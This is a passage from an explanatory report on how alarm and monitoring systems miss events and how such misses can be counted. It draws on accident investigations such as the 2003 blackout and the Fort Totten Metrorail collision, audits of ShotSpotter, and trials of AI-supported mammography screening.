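The sensor worked and the system had the aircraft's height, so better radar would have made no difference. The controller could in principle have noticed the low altitude without an alert, and the NTSB criticised him for not monitoring the flight after he handed it over to the airport tower. It mainly blamed the captain for handling the approach poorly and the other two crew members for not checking it effectively. It listed the FAA's inhibition and poor management of the warning system as contributing factors.

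Suppressing nuisance warnings can be sensible, because experiments on unreliable alarms suggest that a controller who gets dozens of false warnings a day may start ignoring real ones. But a designer can suppress warnings along one approach path or across the whole area, and at Guam the suppressed area included almost everything the system was meant to protect. An FAA evaluation noted the suppression in 1995, but nobody corrected it. For two years, controllers in the tower and the radar room got no low-altitude warnings, which is also what they would have seen if no aircraft had flown dangerously low.

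### An alarm system that stopped without an alarm

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), by a joint US–Canadian task force, describes how it began. At 14:14, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working, and the control room operators received no message that it had failed.

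Between 15:05 and 15:42, three of the company's high-voltage lines failed after touching trees that had grown too tall. Each failure should have set off an alarm, but none did. The operators did not know that the lines had failed, so they did not try to relieve the others, which were carrying more and more of the load. They recognised the alarm problem at about 15:42, 88 minutes after it began. The blackout began to spread uncontrollably at 16:05.

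FirstEnergy's backup computer did not help. When the main server failed at 14:41, the alarm software moved to the backup while still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. A backup computer protects against a fault in the first machine, but not against one that moves with the software.

Technical staff knew about the server failure because they had received an automatic page. They had restarted the server by 15:08, and its diagnostics indicated that all the expected programs were running. The alarm program was running but still wasn't processing alarms. The staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving again, and the operators did not know there was a problem.

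At 14:32, a neighbouring power company telephoned FirstEnergy's operators about a shared line that had briefly disconnected and reconnected five minutes earlier. The operators had received no alarm about it. The call was an independent check that gave them a specific event to look for in their own records, but they did not realise from it that their alarms had failed.

As in the camera control room, a long silence is suspicious if alarms are normally frequent. When alarms arrive at random, on average once every *m* minutes, the chance of getting none for *t* minutes is *e*^(−*t*/*m*). If FirstEnergy had normally received an alarm every ten minutes (an invented figure), an 88-minute silence would have occurred by chance about once in 6,600 such periods. But operators usually welcome a quiet afternoon, and one who is busy with other work may not notice how long it has been since the last alarm.

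The failed alarms were only one cause of the blackout. The task force also blamed FirstEnergy for not trimming trees and for not understanding how vulnerable its network was. The regional organisation responsible for monitoring several companies had trouble with its own monitoring software for most of the afternoon, so the people best placed to notice FirstEnergy's problem also had poor information.

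### Nothing on the display prompts a check

A controller can check a false object by looking at the place where the display shows it. A controller who suspects that the display has left something out has to search the whole airfield, without knowing what is missing or whether anything is.

The search is also much less likely to find an error. In the West African airspace where almost every conflict alert was false, a controller who checked an alert nearly always found that it was wrong. An empty patch of display nearly always turns out to be empty, so a controller who checks such patches has good reason to stop.

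A partly correct display may be harder to question than a blank one. The two targets at LaGuardia stood for real vehicles. A controller who checked each target by looking at the taxiway would have seen something at both positions, and the display would have passed the check. Counting the vehicles and comparing the total with the number of symbols would have exposed the omission. Truck 1 had called itself "Truck 1 and company" on the radio, which indicated that there was more than one vehicle but not that there were seven.

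Looking harder at the same screen seldom helps, and which check could work depends on the cause:

| Cause of the omission | Evidence that could reveal it | A check that would not |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor never saw the object | A different sensor, or a person with a clear view | Replaying the same sensor's data |
| Several objects merged into one | A count from another source, or direct sight | Confirming that each symbol is real |
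| The tracker rejected a weak detection | The raw data | Examining the tracks |
| A rule suppressed the alert | The object's position and height on the display, or the list of suppressed areas | Waiting for an alert |
| The monitor stopped working | Live measurements, or another organisation's monitor | Looking at a quiet alarm screen |

An operator rarely knows in advance which of these causes applies, and no single check covers all five. Raw data would not have revealed a gun that no camera could see, and direct sight would have done little for FirstEnergy's operators, whose lines were many miles away.

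The prompt usually has to come from outside the monitor, as it did with the telephone call to FirstEnergy. The operator then has to choose between another person's report and a display that shows nothing unusual. The person's report deserves more weight than it tends to get, because a caller who describes a particular line at a particular time has probably seen something, while the display could look normal for any of five reasons even if the line has a fault.

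## Can a review after the event find what was never flagged?

An organisation that cannot notice a miss at the time may be able to find it later in its records, depending on which ones the reviewers open.

Reviewers of past alerts check whether each alert was real and whether the operator handled it correctly. They can find false alarms and real alerts that somebody wrongly cancelled, but not misses. An accident investigation starts from a known event and works back to what the monitor did. It can establish that the monitor missed that event, and often why, but not how many others it missed. A search of all recorded data covers everything the monitor examined, flagged or not. Only this search can find misses that nobody knew about, and only if the data still exist and contain some trace of the event besides the monitor's own output.

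### A perfect score from 1,090 alerts

Suppose a manager wants to know the sensitivity of the camera system from the earlier example, which detected 90 of the 100 real events in a million clips. A team reviews all 1,090 alerts without making a mistake and finds 90 real events. The monitor flagged all 90, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. It would also appear to be 100% if the monitor had detected only 20 of the 100 events, because the team would have found only those 20.

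The estimated false-alarm rate is just as wrong. All 1,000 harmless clips in the pile raised an alert, so the rate appears to be 100%, when it is actually 0.1%. Only the positive predictive value, 8%, is correct.

Statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when a test result affects whether anyone finds out the truth about a case. For example, doctors biopsy patients with suspicious scans and send those with clear scans home without one.

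Checking a sample of unflagged clips does not remove the bias by itself. Suppose the team also watches 100,000 randomly chosen unflagged clips and finds one event. Among the clips whose true status the team knows, the monitor flagged 90 of 91 events, or 99%. That figure is still far too high because the team watched every flagged clip but only about a tenth of the unflagged ones, so the one missed event it found represents about ten.

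Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this in 1983. Let *A* be the number of alerts and *U* the number of unflagged cases. Let *r* be the share of checked alerts that were real, and *m* the share of checked unflagged cases that turned out to be real events. The corrected sensitivity is

*Ar* / (*Ar* + *Um*).

Here *Ar* is 90, and *Um* is 998,910 divided by 100,000, or about 10. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 90%, which is right.

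If nobody checks any unflagged clips, *m* is zero divided by zero and the formula gives no answer. Checking the alerts more carefully can't help, because they only affect *Ar*, and a monitor with ninety real alerts could have no misses or thousands.

The correction also assumes that, among cases with the same monitor output, real events are as likely to be checked as non-events. Suppose the team opened only ten unflagged clips, each because somebody had complained, and all ten showed an event. Then *m* would be 1, the formula would count all 998,910 unflagged clips as events, and the sensitivity would come out at 0.009%. That figure is obviously wrong, but a mixture of random checks and complaints could produce an equally wrong one that looked reasonable. Even a random check can mislead if the sample is so small that it contains very few events. With two events instead of one, the estimate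 above would have been 82%.

### The train that disappeared at Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metrorail train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) found that the automatic train control system had stopped detecting the stationary train.

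Metrorail's track is divided into sections called track circuits. Equipment sends an electrical signal along the rails from one end of each section to the other. If the signal arrives, the section registers as vacant. A train's wheels divert the signal, so its absence means the section is occupied. In a 738-foot section called B2-304, a stray signal was leaking from the transmitter to the receiver through the equipment racks instead of the rails. It resembled the real signal closely enough for the section to register as vacant with a train standing on it.

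Five days before the accident, a crew replaced a part of this circuit and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to make it work. The stray signal grew stronger too, and from then on the section missed almost every train.

An undetected train received no speed command, which its controls treated as a command to stop. Most trains coasted into the next section, which detected them, and continued normally. But train 214 entered B2-304 at only about 25 mph because of congestion and stopped entirely inside it. The control system then commanded the following train to travel at 55 mph.

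The NTSB found no record of any train operator reporting the problem during those five days. Operators were used to losing their speed commands briefly, and train 214's operator assumed he was too close to the train in front. An organisation that counted only reported failures would have found none before the accident that killed nine people.

The investigators had unusually good ground truth because both trains were still standing in B2-304 after the collision, while the relay for that section still indicated that it was vacant. The investigators also recreated the controllers' screens from archived data. Such a replay is useful for judging what the controllers could have known, but it repeats any errors in the processed data, as the replay at LaGuardia did. Without the wreckage or other evidence of where the trains were, the investigators could not have told from the replay that a section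 shown as vacant was occupied.

### Eight thousand alarms a week

The failures at B2-304 did set off alarms. Software in the control centre compared neighbouring sections and raised an alarm if one registered as vacant when the pattern suggested a train was there. It raised about 3,000 of these alarms a week, plus about 5,000 for sections that registered as occupied with no train there, or one alarm every 76 seconds on average. About 100 of the system's 3,000 track circuits produced most of the alarms.

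The transit authority had classed these alarms as minor, so the software deleted them after 60 seconds if nobody acknowledged them. The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to know that a collision was coming.

Another rule removed trains from the screen. Faulty circuits often made the software display trains that did not exist, so the software deleted a train without an alarm if all the sections under it showed as vacant for 30 seconds. It deleted more than 1,000 such "ghost trains" a week. A real train that the track had stopped detecting would have met the same conditions.

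### A search that already existed

The transit authority had known since 2005 that a track circuit could fail in this way. That June, a section of track in the tunnel near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains, one after the other. Each time, the operator of the following train saw the danger and braked, stopping by their own estimates about 50 feet and 20 feet short. About an hour and a half later, an engineer working on a different fault learned of this only because he overheard someone mention it.

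He and two colleagues found the failing section in the recorded data, and the authority then developed a software "loss-of-shunt tool" to search for others. It looked for any section that became vacant less than three seconds after the next one became occupied. A Metrorail car is about 75 feet long, so a four-car train would have to travel at 68 mph to clear the boundary between two sections in that time. If the record shows a train doing so, it is more likely that the first section stopped detecting the train too early.

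The tool can find misses without a second type of sensor because every train crosses many sections, and the neighbouring sections usually detect it even when one fails. It would not work if several neighbouring sections failed together, and the original version did not cover interlockings, where trains can switch tracks. A camera watching a single doorway has no neighbouring cameras whose detections can be compared with its own, so a person or different software must review its recordings to find misses.

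Engineers ran the tool every week at first. After about a year they handed it to the maintenance department and recommended running it once a month on three hours of peak traffic. At a public hearing after the accident, a superintendent testified that he had been told it was run monthly, and weekly by some managers, but he could find no records of this.

The department might not have prevented the collision even if it had followed the recommendation. B2-304 had been missing nearly every train for only five days, so a monthly run on a random day would have had about a one-in-six chance of falling in that period. A weekly run would have had about a five-in-seven chance, but somebody would still have had to act on the result before the accident.

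Monthly searches would have been much better at finding long-lasting faults. Another section, B1-245, repeatedly failed to detect trains between January 2008 and August 2009 while crews replaced one part after another. Finding such cases might have led engineers to the underlying defect, but that is far from certain. They had examined the Rosslyn equipment closely in 2005 and thought the most likely cause was an electrical fault between two cables. Tests didn't show until 2009 that the Rosslyn equipment had the same kind of stray signal as the equipment at Fort Totten.

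The NTSB put more weight on a simpler test, in which technicians connect the rails with a wire or resistor to imitate a train's wheels. B2-304 reliably detected this imitation train at one end of the section but not in the middle. After Rosslyn, the authority had issued a bulletin requiring a test in the middle, but the five technicians and one supervisor interviewed about it did not know of the requirement. The NTSB included the failure to make this test routine in the probable cause, along with the faulty equipment. It listed poor monitoring of the train control system as a contributing factor.

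After the accident, engineers began reviewing the tool's results twice a day. In September and October 2009 they tested 96 circuits that the data suggested might have failed to detect a train, and found that 20 had the same kind of stray signal as B2-304. By the end of the year they had tested every circuit and found 82 with stray signals in both the transmitter and the receiver, though only eight needed correction under the authority's threshold. Testing the equipment can reveal a weak circuit before it fails to detect a train, whereas the tool can find it only after that failure.

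### Data that nobody kept

A review can search all the data only if someone stored it, and raw data take up a lot of space. At one byte per cell, the Venice airport radar described earlier would produce about 350 gigabytes a day before compression. Fifty tracks, at an assumed 100 bytes each per second, would need less than half a gigabyte a day. An organisation that keeps only the tracks can replay what its controllers saw but cannot search for objects the tracker rejected. Likewise, a camera company that saves only flagged clips cannot search for misses, because they were in the footage it discarded.

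Metrorail's archive recorded each change between vacant and occupied, which was enough to apply the three-second rule. It did not contain the electrical waveform that would have shown the stray signal, so investigators had to test the equipment itself. They could do this for Rosslyn because an engineer had kept the old modules in his office. The Rosslyn section entered service in 1977, but the surviving data began in October 1988 and were incomplete. They showed intermittent failures from the start of that period, so nobody can say when the fault began.

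Other records were also missing. The train that struck train 214 had no onboard recorder, so investigators could not establish for certain what its operator did before the crash. In five earlier Metrorail accidents since December 2006, only six of the 11 installed recorders yielded accident data. The authority kept employees' signed acknowledgments of safety bulletins for only two years, so it could not show who had received the bulletin about testing the middle of a section.

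### Judging a miss when the outcome is known

People who know how an event ended tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was, an effect called hindsight bias. Section B2-304 had registered false trains on and off since December 2007, and a work order to repair it was open on the day of the accident. Those facts look like a clear warning to someone who knows that the accident killed nine people.

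At the time, the repair order was one of ten open on the line. It concerned the safe kind of error, in which an empty section registers as occupied and trains stop unnecessarily. No evidence showed that the section had been failing to detect trains just before the part was replaced on 17 June. The NTSB still criticised managers for giving low priority to train control faults in general. That criticism covers years of decisions and does not depend on knowing which circuit would fail.

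The same difficulty affects reviews of images. In the 2004 mammography experiment, the readers who judged which cancers were visible already knew where each one was. This probably made faint signs easier to see, so they may have called some cancers visible that nobody could reasonably have found. A fairer review would mix the missed case with ordinary ones and give them all to readers who don't know the outcome. That takes more time, and it is hardly possible after an accident that everyone has heard about.

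### Missed gunshots in New York

New York's police use ShotSpotter, a network of more than 2,000 acoustic sensors for detecting gunfire. Company staff review suspicious sounds and alert the police if they think they hear a gunshot. The review is designed to take less than a minute. The New York City Comptroller's June 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* examined how the police decided whether the system was right.

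| Category | How it was established |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | After an alert, police had evidence such as a gun, ballistics, video, a victim, a witness or a 911 call |
| Unconfirmed | Officers responded to an alert but found too little evidence to confirm a shot |
| Unfounded | Officers decided that something else, such as firecrackers, had caused the alert |
| Missed | The sensors detected nothing, but police learned of a shooting from a 911 call or a patrol |
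| False negative | The software or a company reviewer dismissed the sound, but police reported that a shooting had occurred |

In June 2023 the police responded to 940 alerts, of which 122 were confirmed, 771 unconfirmed and 47 unfounded. If the confirmations were correct, the positive predictive value was at least 13%, and it could have been as high as 95% if every unconfirmed alert was a real shot. The police say later evidence may confirm more shootings, but they do not track these changes. The company argued that the audit used the wrong measures, according to Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter costs, benefits*.

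The police contract set a target of 90% for a different score, the number of alerts divided by the sum of alerts, missed shootings and false negatives. The score resembles sensitivity, except that it counts every alert as a success, including those caused by firecrackers. In 2022 the system issued 1,518 alerts in Manhattan, missed 156 known shootings and had 57 false negatives, for a score of 88%. Another 1,518 alerts for firecrackers would have raised the score to 93%.

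A better estimate would count only confirmed shootings. Across the city, 20% of alerts were confirmed in July 2022 and 17% in September. If Manhattan's alerts were confirmed at similar rates all year, between 258 and 304 of them were confirmed shootings, and the system detected about 55–59% of the shootings known to the police. This estimate is rough because Manhattan's rates may have differed from the city's.

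Even that figure is probably too high, because of verification bias. An alert sends officers to look for evidence, but without an alert they depend on a 911 call or a patrol to learn of a shooting. Of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, 33 (27%) had no 911 call. If the sensors had missed those 33, most would probably never have been counted. The true share of shootings without a 911 call may be higher than 27%, because a call could itself confirm a shooting.

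In principle, someone could search the recorded audio for gunshots the system missed. But in a 2019 privacy review, the Policing Project at New York University's law school recommended storing less audio on the sensors, and the company says it adopted the recommendation. This protects people whose conversations the microphones might pick up, but it also leaves less audio to check later.

The New York City Comptroller recommended publishing the numbers of missed shootings and false negatives, and the police neither agreed nor disagreed. The comptroller later refused to register an extension of the contract, on the grounds that it broke the city's procurement rules, according to the comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*. Brooklyn Defenders, a public defence organisation critical of the system, obtained police tracking data that go back to 2015.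 The longer record can give a better estimate of how often alerts were confirmed, but it covers only alerts, so it cannot by itself show how many shootings the system missed.

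## How can missed detections be counted?

To count misses, an organisation can watch some of the clips that raised no alert, compare the monitor with a second source, plant test events, or wait for missed events to come to light. Each method relies on assumptions, and the resulting count usually looks the same whether or not those assumptions hold.

### Random samples of the unflagged clips

The simplest method is to watch a random sample of the unflagged clips and scale up the number of events found, which avoids verification bias. This works only if the reviewer recognises the events in the sample, which is harder when events are this rare.

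In the camera example, ten misses are among 998,910 unflagged clips. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each clip could watch 3,000 of them in a little over eight hours. That sample would contain 0.03 misses on average, so the reviewer would find no misses about 97% of the time.

If a share *p* of the unflagged clips are misses, the chance that *n* random clips contain none is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a team checks 3,000 clips and finds no misses, the limit is 0.1%, or about 1,000 misses in a million unflagged clips. Since the monitor has 90 hits, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 8% to 100%, so the team has learned very little about the monitor.

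A reviewer would have to watch about 259,000 clips, which would take about 720 hours, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the ten misses. Seeing exactly one would still give a poor estimate, of about four misses in total.

Random sampling is much more practical when misses are common. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied how social media platforms could measure what their automated moderation misses. The EU law in the title requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of these systems but does not define the term. The researchers ran a simple keyword filter on about 1.7 million comments that people had already labelled as toxic or not. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

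Toxic comments made up 4.1% of those the filter let through. By the standard formula, a random sample of about 2,250 would estimate that share to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence. If only one comment in 1,000 were toxic, the same precision would require a sample of about 96,000. In the camera example, reviewers would have to watch about nine-tenths of the unflagged clips, so sampling would save them little work.

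### Sampling by score

If the monitor scores its clips, a reviewer can start with those just below the alert threshold. If eight of the ten misses were in the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged clips, the reviewer would find all eight by checking about 10,000 clips, which would take about 28 hours.

The search would not find the two misses with low scores, so it gives a minimum number of misses and a maximum sensitivity, here 90 out of 98, or 92%. The worse the scores are at picking out misses, the more the search overestimates sensitivity. Here the estimate is close to the true 90% because eight of the ten misses had high scores. If only two had high scores, the same search would put the sensitivity at 98%.

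In breast screening, looking for missed cancers only among the mammograms that an AI scores highest can leave out many of them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of an AI that scores mammograms, with 10 as the highest score. The newer version gave a 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, but to only 44.5% of those found between screenings. A search of the top-scoring mammograms would have left out more than half of the second group, though some of those cancers may not have been visible at the time. The older version gave a 10 to 87.1% of the first group and 45.0% of the second, so the upgrade raised the share only for cancers that radiologists were already finding.

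High scores can still show where a better check is worthwhile. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of women with negative mammograms. Software identified 1,315 of them as high-risk, and researchers randomly assigned these women to MRI or no extra scan. They then counted "early detection failures", meaning cancers that appeared between screenings, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. Over 27 months, there were 26.1 failures per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 17 women compared with three. The trial compared only women with high scores, so it can't show how many cancers were missed among women with lower scores.

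To estimate the total number of misses, the reviewer also has to sample low-scoring clips and give them more weight. Suppose there are ten misses, eight among the 10,000 highest-scoring clips and two among the rest. The reviewer watches all 10,000 and a random one in 100 of the rest, counting each miss found in that sample as 100. This method is unbiased, which means that the estimates would average ten over many such reviews, but no single review would give an estimate of ten. About 98% of reviews would find neither low-scoring miss and estimate eight, while nearly 2% would find one and estimate 108.

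Weighted sampling works better when errors are less rare. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divided cases into groups and favoured those within each group that looked likely to be errors. For a classifier of handwritten digits that was wrong about 1% of the time, checking 100 images chosen this way estimated the error rate about as precisely as checking 900 chosen at random. On a small set of breast cancer data, choosing cases by a poorly suited score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but combining the score with groups did better than random sampling. The lowest error rate in their experiments was 0.44%, over 400 times the rate of misses among the unflagged clips.

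Wei and colleagues grouped comments by the score a second classifier gave them, which reduced the labelling work by up to half. With the worst choices of groups and sample sizes, the grouping didn't reduce the work at all. A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias its estimates, because people still judge a random sample from every group.

### Comparison with a second source

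Another approach uses a second, incomplete list of events to estimate how many are missing from both lists. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and see what share of a later catch has tags. The Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen first tried it in the 1890s, on plaice in a fjord, according to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022).

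In the camera example, suppose security guards report 60 real events and the monitor also flagged 54 of them. The monitor caught 90% of the guards' events, so the 90 real events it flagged should be about 90% of all real events. The estimated total is 90 × 60 / 54 = 100.

| | Reported by guards | Not reported by guards |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 54 | 36 |
| Not flagged | 6 | about 4 (estimated) |

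The guards found six of the monitor's misses, and the formula estimates that there were four more that nobody found. People have to confirm that the reported events are real and match them to alerts, but they don't have to watch the unflagged clips. The result is still rough, because chance could easily have made the overlap a little larger or smaller. With only 60 events from the guards, a 95% interval for the monitor's sensitivity runs from about 80% to 95%, or from 23 misses down to four.

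The formula also assumes that the sources are independent, so that an event recorded by one is no more likely than any other event to be recorded by the second. Cameras and guards may both detect a larger share of events in a bright corridor than in a dark car park. If such shared blind spots raise the overlap from 54 to 58, the estimated total falls to about 93, and the monitor appears to have missed three events instead of ten. If the guards wrote their reports after seeing the alerts, the overlap might be all 60, and the formula would give no misses.

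Missed matches between reports cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If the guards' reports gave the wrong time for four of the 54 shared events and nobody matched them, the estimate would rise to 108. Reports of events that never happened would also inflate it.

Gjertsen and colleagues had a rare chance to check such an estimate against more complete records. They studied fatal accidents at work in Norway between 2000 and 2003, excluding industries such as shipping and offshore oil. The labour inspectorate had registered 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 in both. The formula gives 246 deaths, of which 32 would be missing from both registers. The researchers then searched two compensation registers and found 32 more deaths.

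The perfect match was partly luck. When the researchers paired the inspectorate with one of the compensation registers instead, the estimate was 265. The 246 deaths they found may also be an incomplete count, because a model based on three of the registers estimated that those three had missed between 10 and 14 deaths, and the fourth register added only five. Still, both pairings gave estimates much closer to the truth than the inspectorate's own count.

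The researchers had expected the registers to be linked, because police, inspectors and doctors tell one another about deaths at work. Their statistical test found no significant link, but with so few deaths it could have missed a modest one. Other registers have clearer links. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of reporting in Belgium, notes that the microbiologists who supplied its second list also had a legal duty to report cases to the first. Such a link would make the estimated total too low and the reporting system look more complete than it is.

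It is impossible to tell from two sources whether they are linked. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends at least three, but found only one study that used three. A third source helps only if it doesn't share the weakness of the other two. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) applies the method to two people searching for the same set of papers, and it could also be applied to two reviewers watching the same footage. The overlap between the events they find would help estimate how many visible events both missed, but not how many happened outside the camera's view.

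### Planted tests

Testers can stage events instead of searching for real ones. If they carried a dummy weapon past the cameras 100 times and the monitor flagged 90 of the attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to such tests would be about 83% to 94%. Staged tests take far less work than watching 259,000 clips and give a more useful answer, provided that they resemble real events.

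Airports use a system called threat image projection every day. It adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the projected image. If not, staff search the bag. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

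The main result is a hit rate, the share of projected items that the screener detects. In the European Union, screeners who score too low must have more training. The hit rate measures the screener's performance and not the X-ray machine's, because the item is added after the machine has made the image. A material that the machine shows poorly in a real bag might be clear in a projection. A test of an automated monitor requires the item to be added before the monitor analyses the image. To test the sensor as well, someone has to carry a real object through the checkpoint.

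Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared projection scores with covert test results at a European airport. They had 1.2 million projections from 728 screeners over four years, and almost 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners who scored better on projections also did better in covert tests. The odds of finding the real item were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in projection score.

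However, the projection scores overestimated real detection. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests and a larger share of the projections. Projection scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners improved or because they came to recognize the images. The average screener saw 345 projections every six months, from two libraries of about 1,000 images each. Buser and colleagues conclude that the scores are useful for comparing screeners or tracking changes over time, but that a score of 90% does not mean a screener would detect 90% of actual threats.

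The 79% is not conclusive either, because it depends on which tests the airport chose. The odds of finding an item in the most difficult category were about an eighth of those in the easiest. A different mix of tests would have produced a different average, and nobody knows what mix of items real attackers would choose.

Comparing individual screeners also takes many projections. At first, a rough ranking required about 93 per screener. By the last six months, when the scores were higher and closer together, it required 189. The most demanding standard, suitable for decisions about someone's job, would then have required 728, more than any screener had seen.

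Some projections look unrealistic. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 24% had visible faults, such as an object that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle. Another common problem was an unlikely hiding place, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In all, 34% had a fault or an unrealistic scene. The figure was 65% for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% for items projected onto bags.

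These figures may overstate what screeners notice at work, because the researchers had spent an hour explaining the faults. When asked more generally, the screeners rated only 14% of the images as artificial. But a screener who has learned to look for floating objects may score well on projections and still miss a real bomb.

Projections may also change how screeners treat bags without them. They make targets more frequent, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect, and give screeners feedback that they almost never get from real threats. But when a bag contains a real threat, the system still reports that there is no projection. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as projections may take this message to mean that the bag is safe.

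### Cancers found between screenings

Sometimes a miss is discovered without anyone looking for it. A cancer that radiologists overlook may keep growing until the woman notices a lump. Cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years of a woman's last one, are called interval cancers. Researchers can link the diagnosis to the earlier mammogram and count it against the screening programme.

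A count of interval cancers can overstate the number of misses. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains that dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, and that some tumours grow quickly after the screening. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists review the mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sort them into clear misses, those with minimal signs, and those with nothing to find. The count can also be too low, because a slow-growing cancer that radiologists overlook in one round and detect in the next is not an interval cancer.

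A randomised trial reduces these problems because fast-growing and hidden cancers should be about equally common in both groups. The MASAI trial in Sweden assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the final results. The total numbers of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

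| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI method no worse if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and it narrowly passed. But the result is consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower, but chance could easily explain a difference of 11 cases. An expert panel also notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the reduction was not statistically significant.

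The rise in sensitivity was significant, but most of it came from cancers detected at screening. Radiologists detected about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, as calculated from the published figures. The AI group therefore had about 76 more detected cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If it had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. The usual method would presumably have found many of the remaining extra cancers at a later screening, but some might never have caused any harm. The expert panel thinks the extra detections were probably a real benefit because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, but two years of follow-up cannot settle this.

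These results are for radiologists and software together. The final ones came out nearly five years after the first women entered the trial in April 2021. The trial used version 1.7 of its software, the older of the two versions whose AI scores are compared above. An organisation that waits for outcomes may have replaced its monitor by the time it gets them.

Trials must include many women because interval cancers are so rare. In November 2026, England started a trial of AI in breast screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

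### Misses that never come to light

Follow-up works in breast screening because the programme knows whom it screened, a missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, and a doctor then records it under the patient's name. Most other kinds of monitoring lack at least one of these conditions. A passenger who carries a forgotten knife past a screener will probably land without anyone noticing the knife. A student may take a gun to school and home again without showing it to anyone. If an intruder steals nothing, the owner has no reason to look at the footage, and the system may delete it within weeks.

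The misses that an organisation hears about are mostly the ones that caused harm, and it can't estimate the total from their number alone. Suppose that one in 20 of the camera system's misses eventually led to a complaint or a police report. With ten misses a day, the organisation would hear of about one every two days. To estimate the total from these reports, it would need to know that one in 20 misses is reported, and it could learn that only by counting the misses in some other way.

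## Which sensors, displays and alerts make checking easier?

An organisation can count misses to learn how often its monitor fails, but counting doesn't improve the operator's screen. Better equipment makes checking easier only if it addresses the specific failure behind a false alarm, a false object or an omission. Transponders on fire trucks, for example, would not help a power company whose alarm software has stalled.

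### Transponders on airport vehicles

Transponders address omissions like the one at LaGuardia, where the radar echoes of closely spaced trucks kept merging. According to the FAA's *Enhancing Surface Safety*, the usual unit finds its position by satellite navigation and broadcasts it with a call sign, typically on 978 MHz. Two trucks whose echoes merge still send two call signs, so the tower's system can tell them apart.

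Ten months before the collision, the FAA bulletin *Improve Airfield Safety with Vehicle Movement Area Transmitters (VMATs)* (2025) urged airport operators to fit these units to their own vehicles and to encourage other organisations on the airfield to do the same. The bulletin is labelled "Advisory" and "Non-Directive", so no airport had to comply.

On 13 May 2026, after the collision, the FAA announced an additional $16.5 million to equip about 1,900 of its own vehicles, or roughly $8,700 each. The truck at LaGuardia, however, belonged to the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey. Airports can use federal grants to equip their vehicles, and more than 50 had expressed interest by then.

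The Port Authority said in April that it would install transponders on fire trucks and other rescue vehicles at its three main airports (Shipkowski, 2026, *Trackers will be added to emergency vehicles at LaGuardia*). Phoenix's main airport, Sky Harbor, is going from five transponders to 90. The 85 new ones cost over half a million dollars (FOX 10, *Phoenix buys 85 tracking transponders for Sky Harbor to increase safety*), which works out to about $6,000 or more per vehicle.

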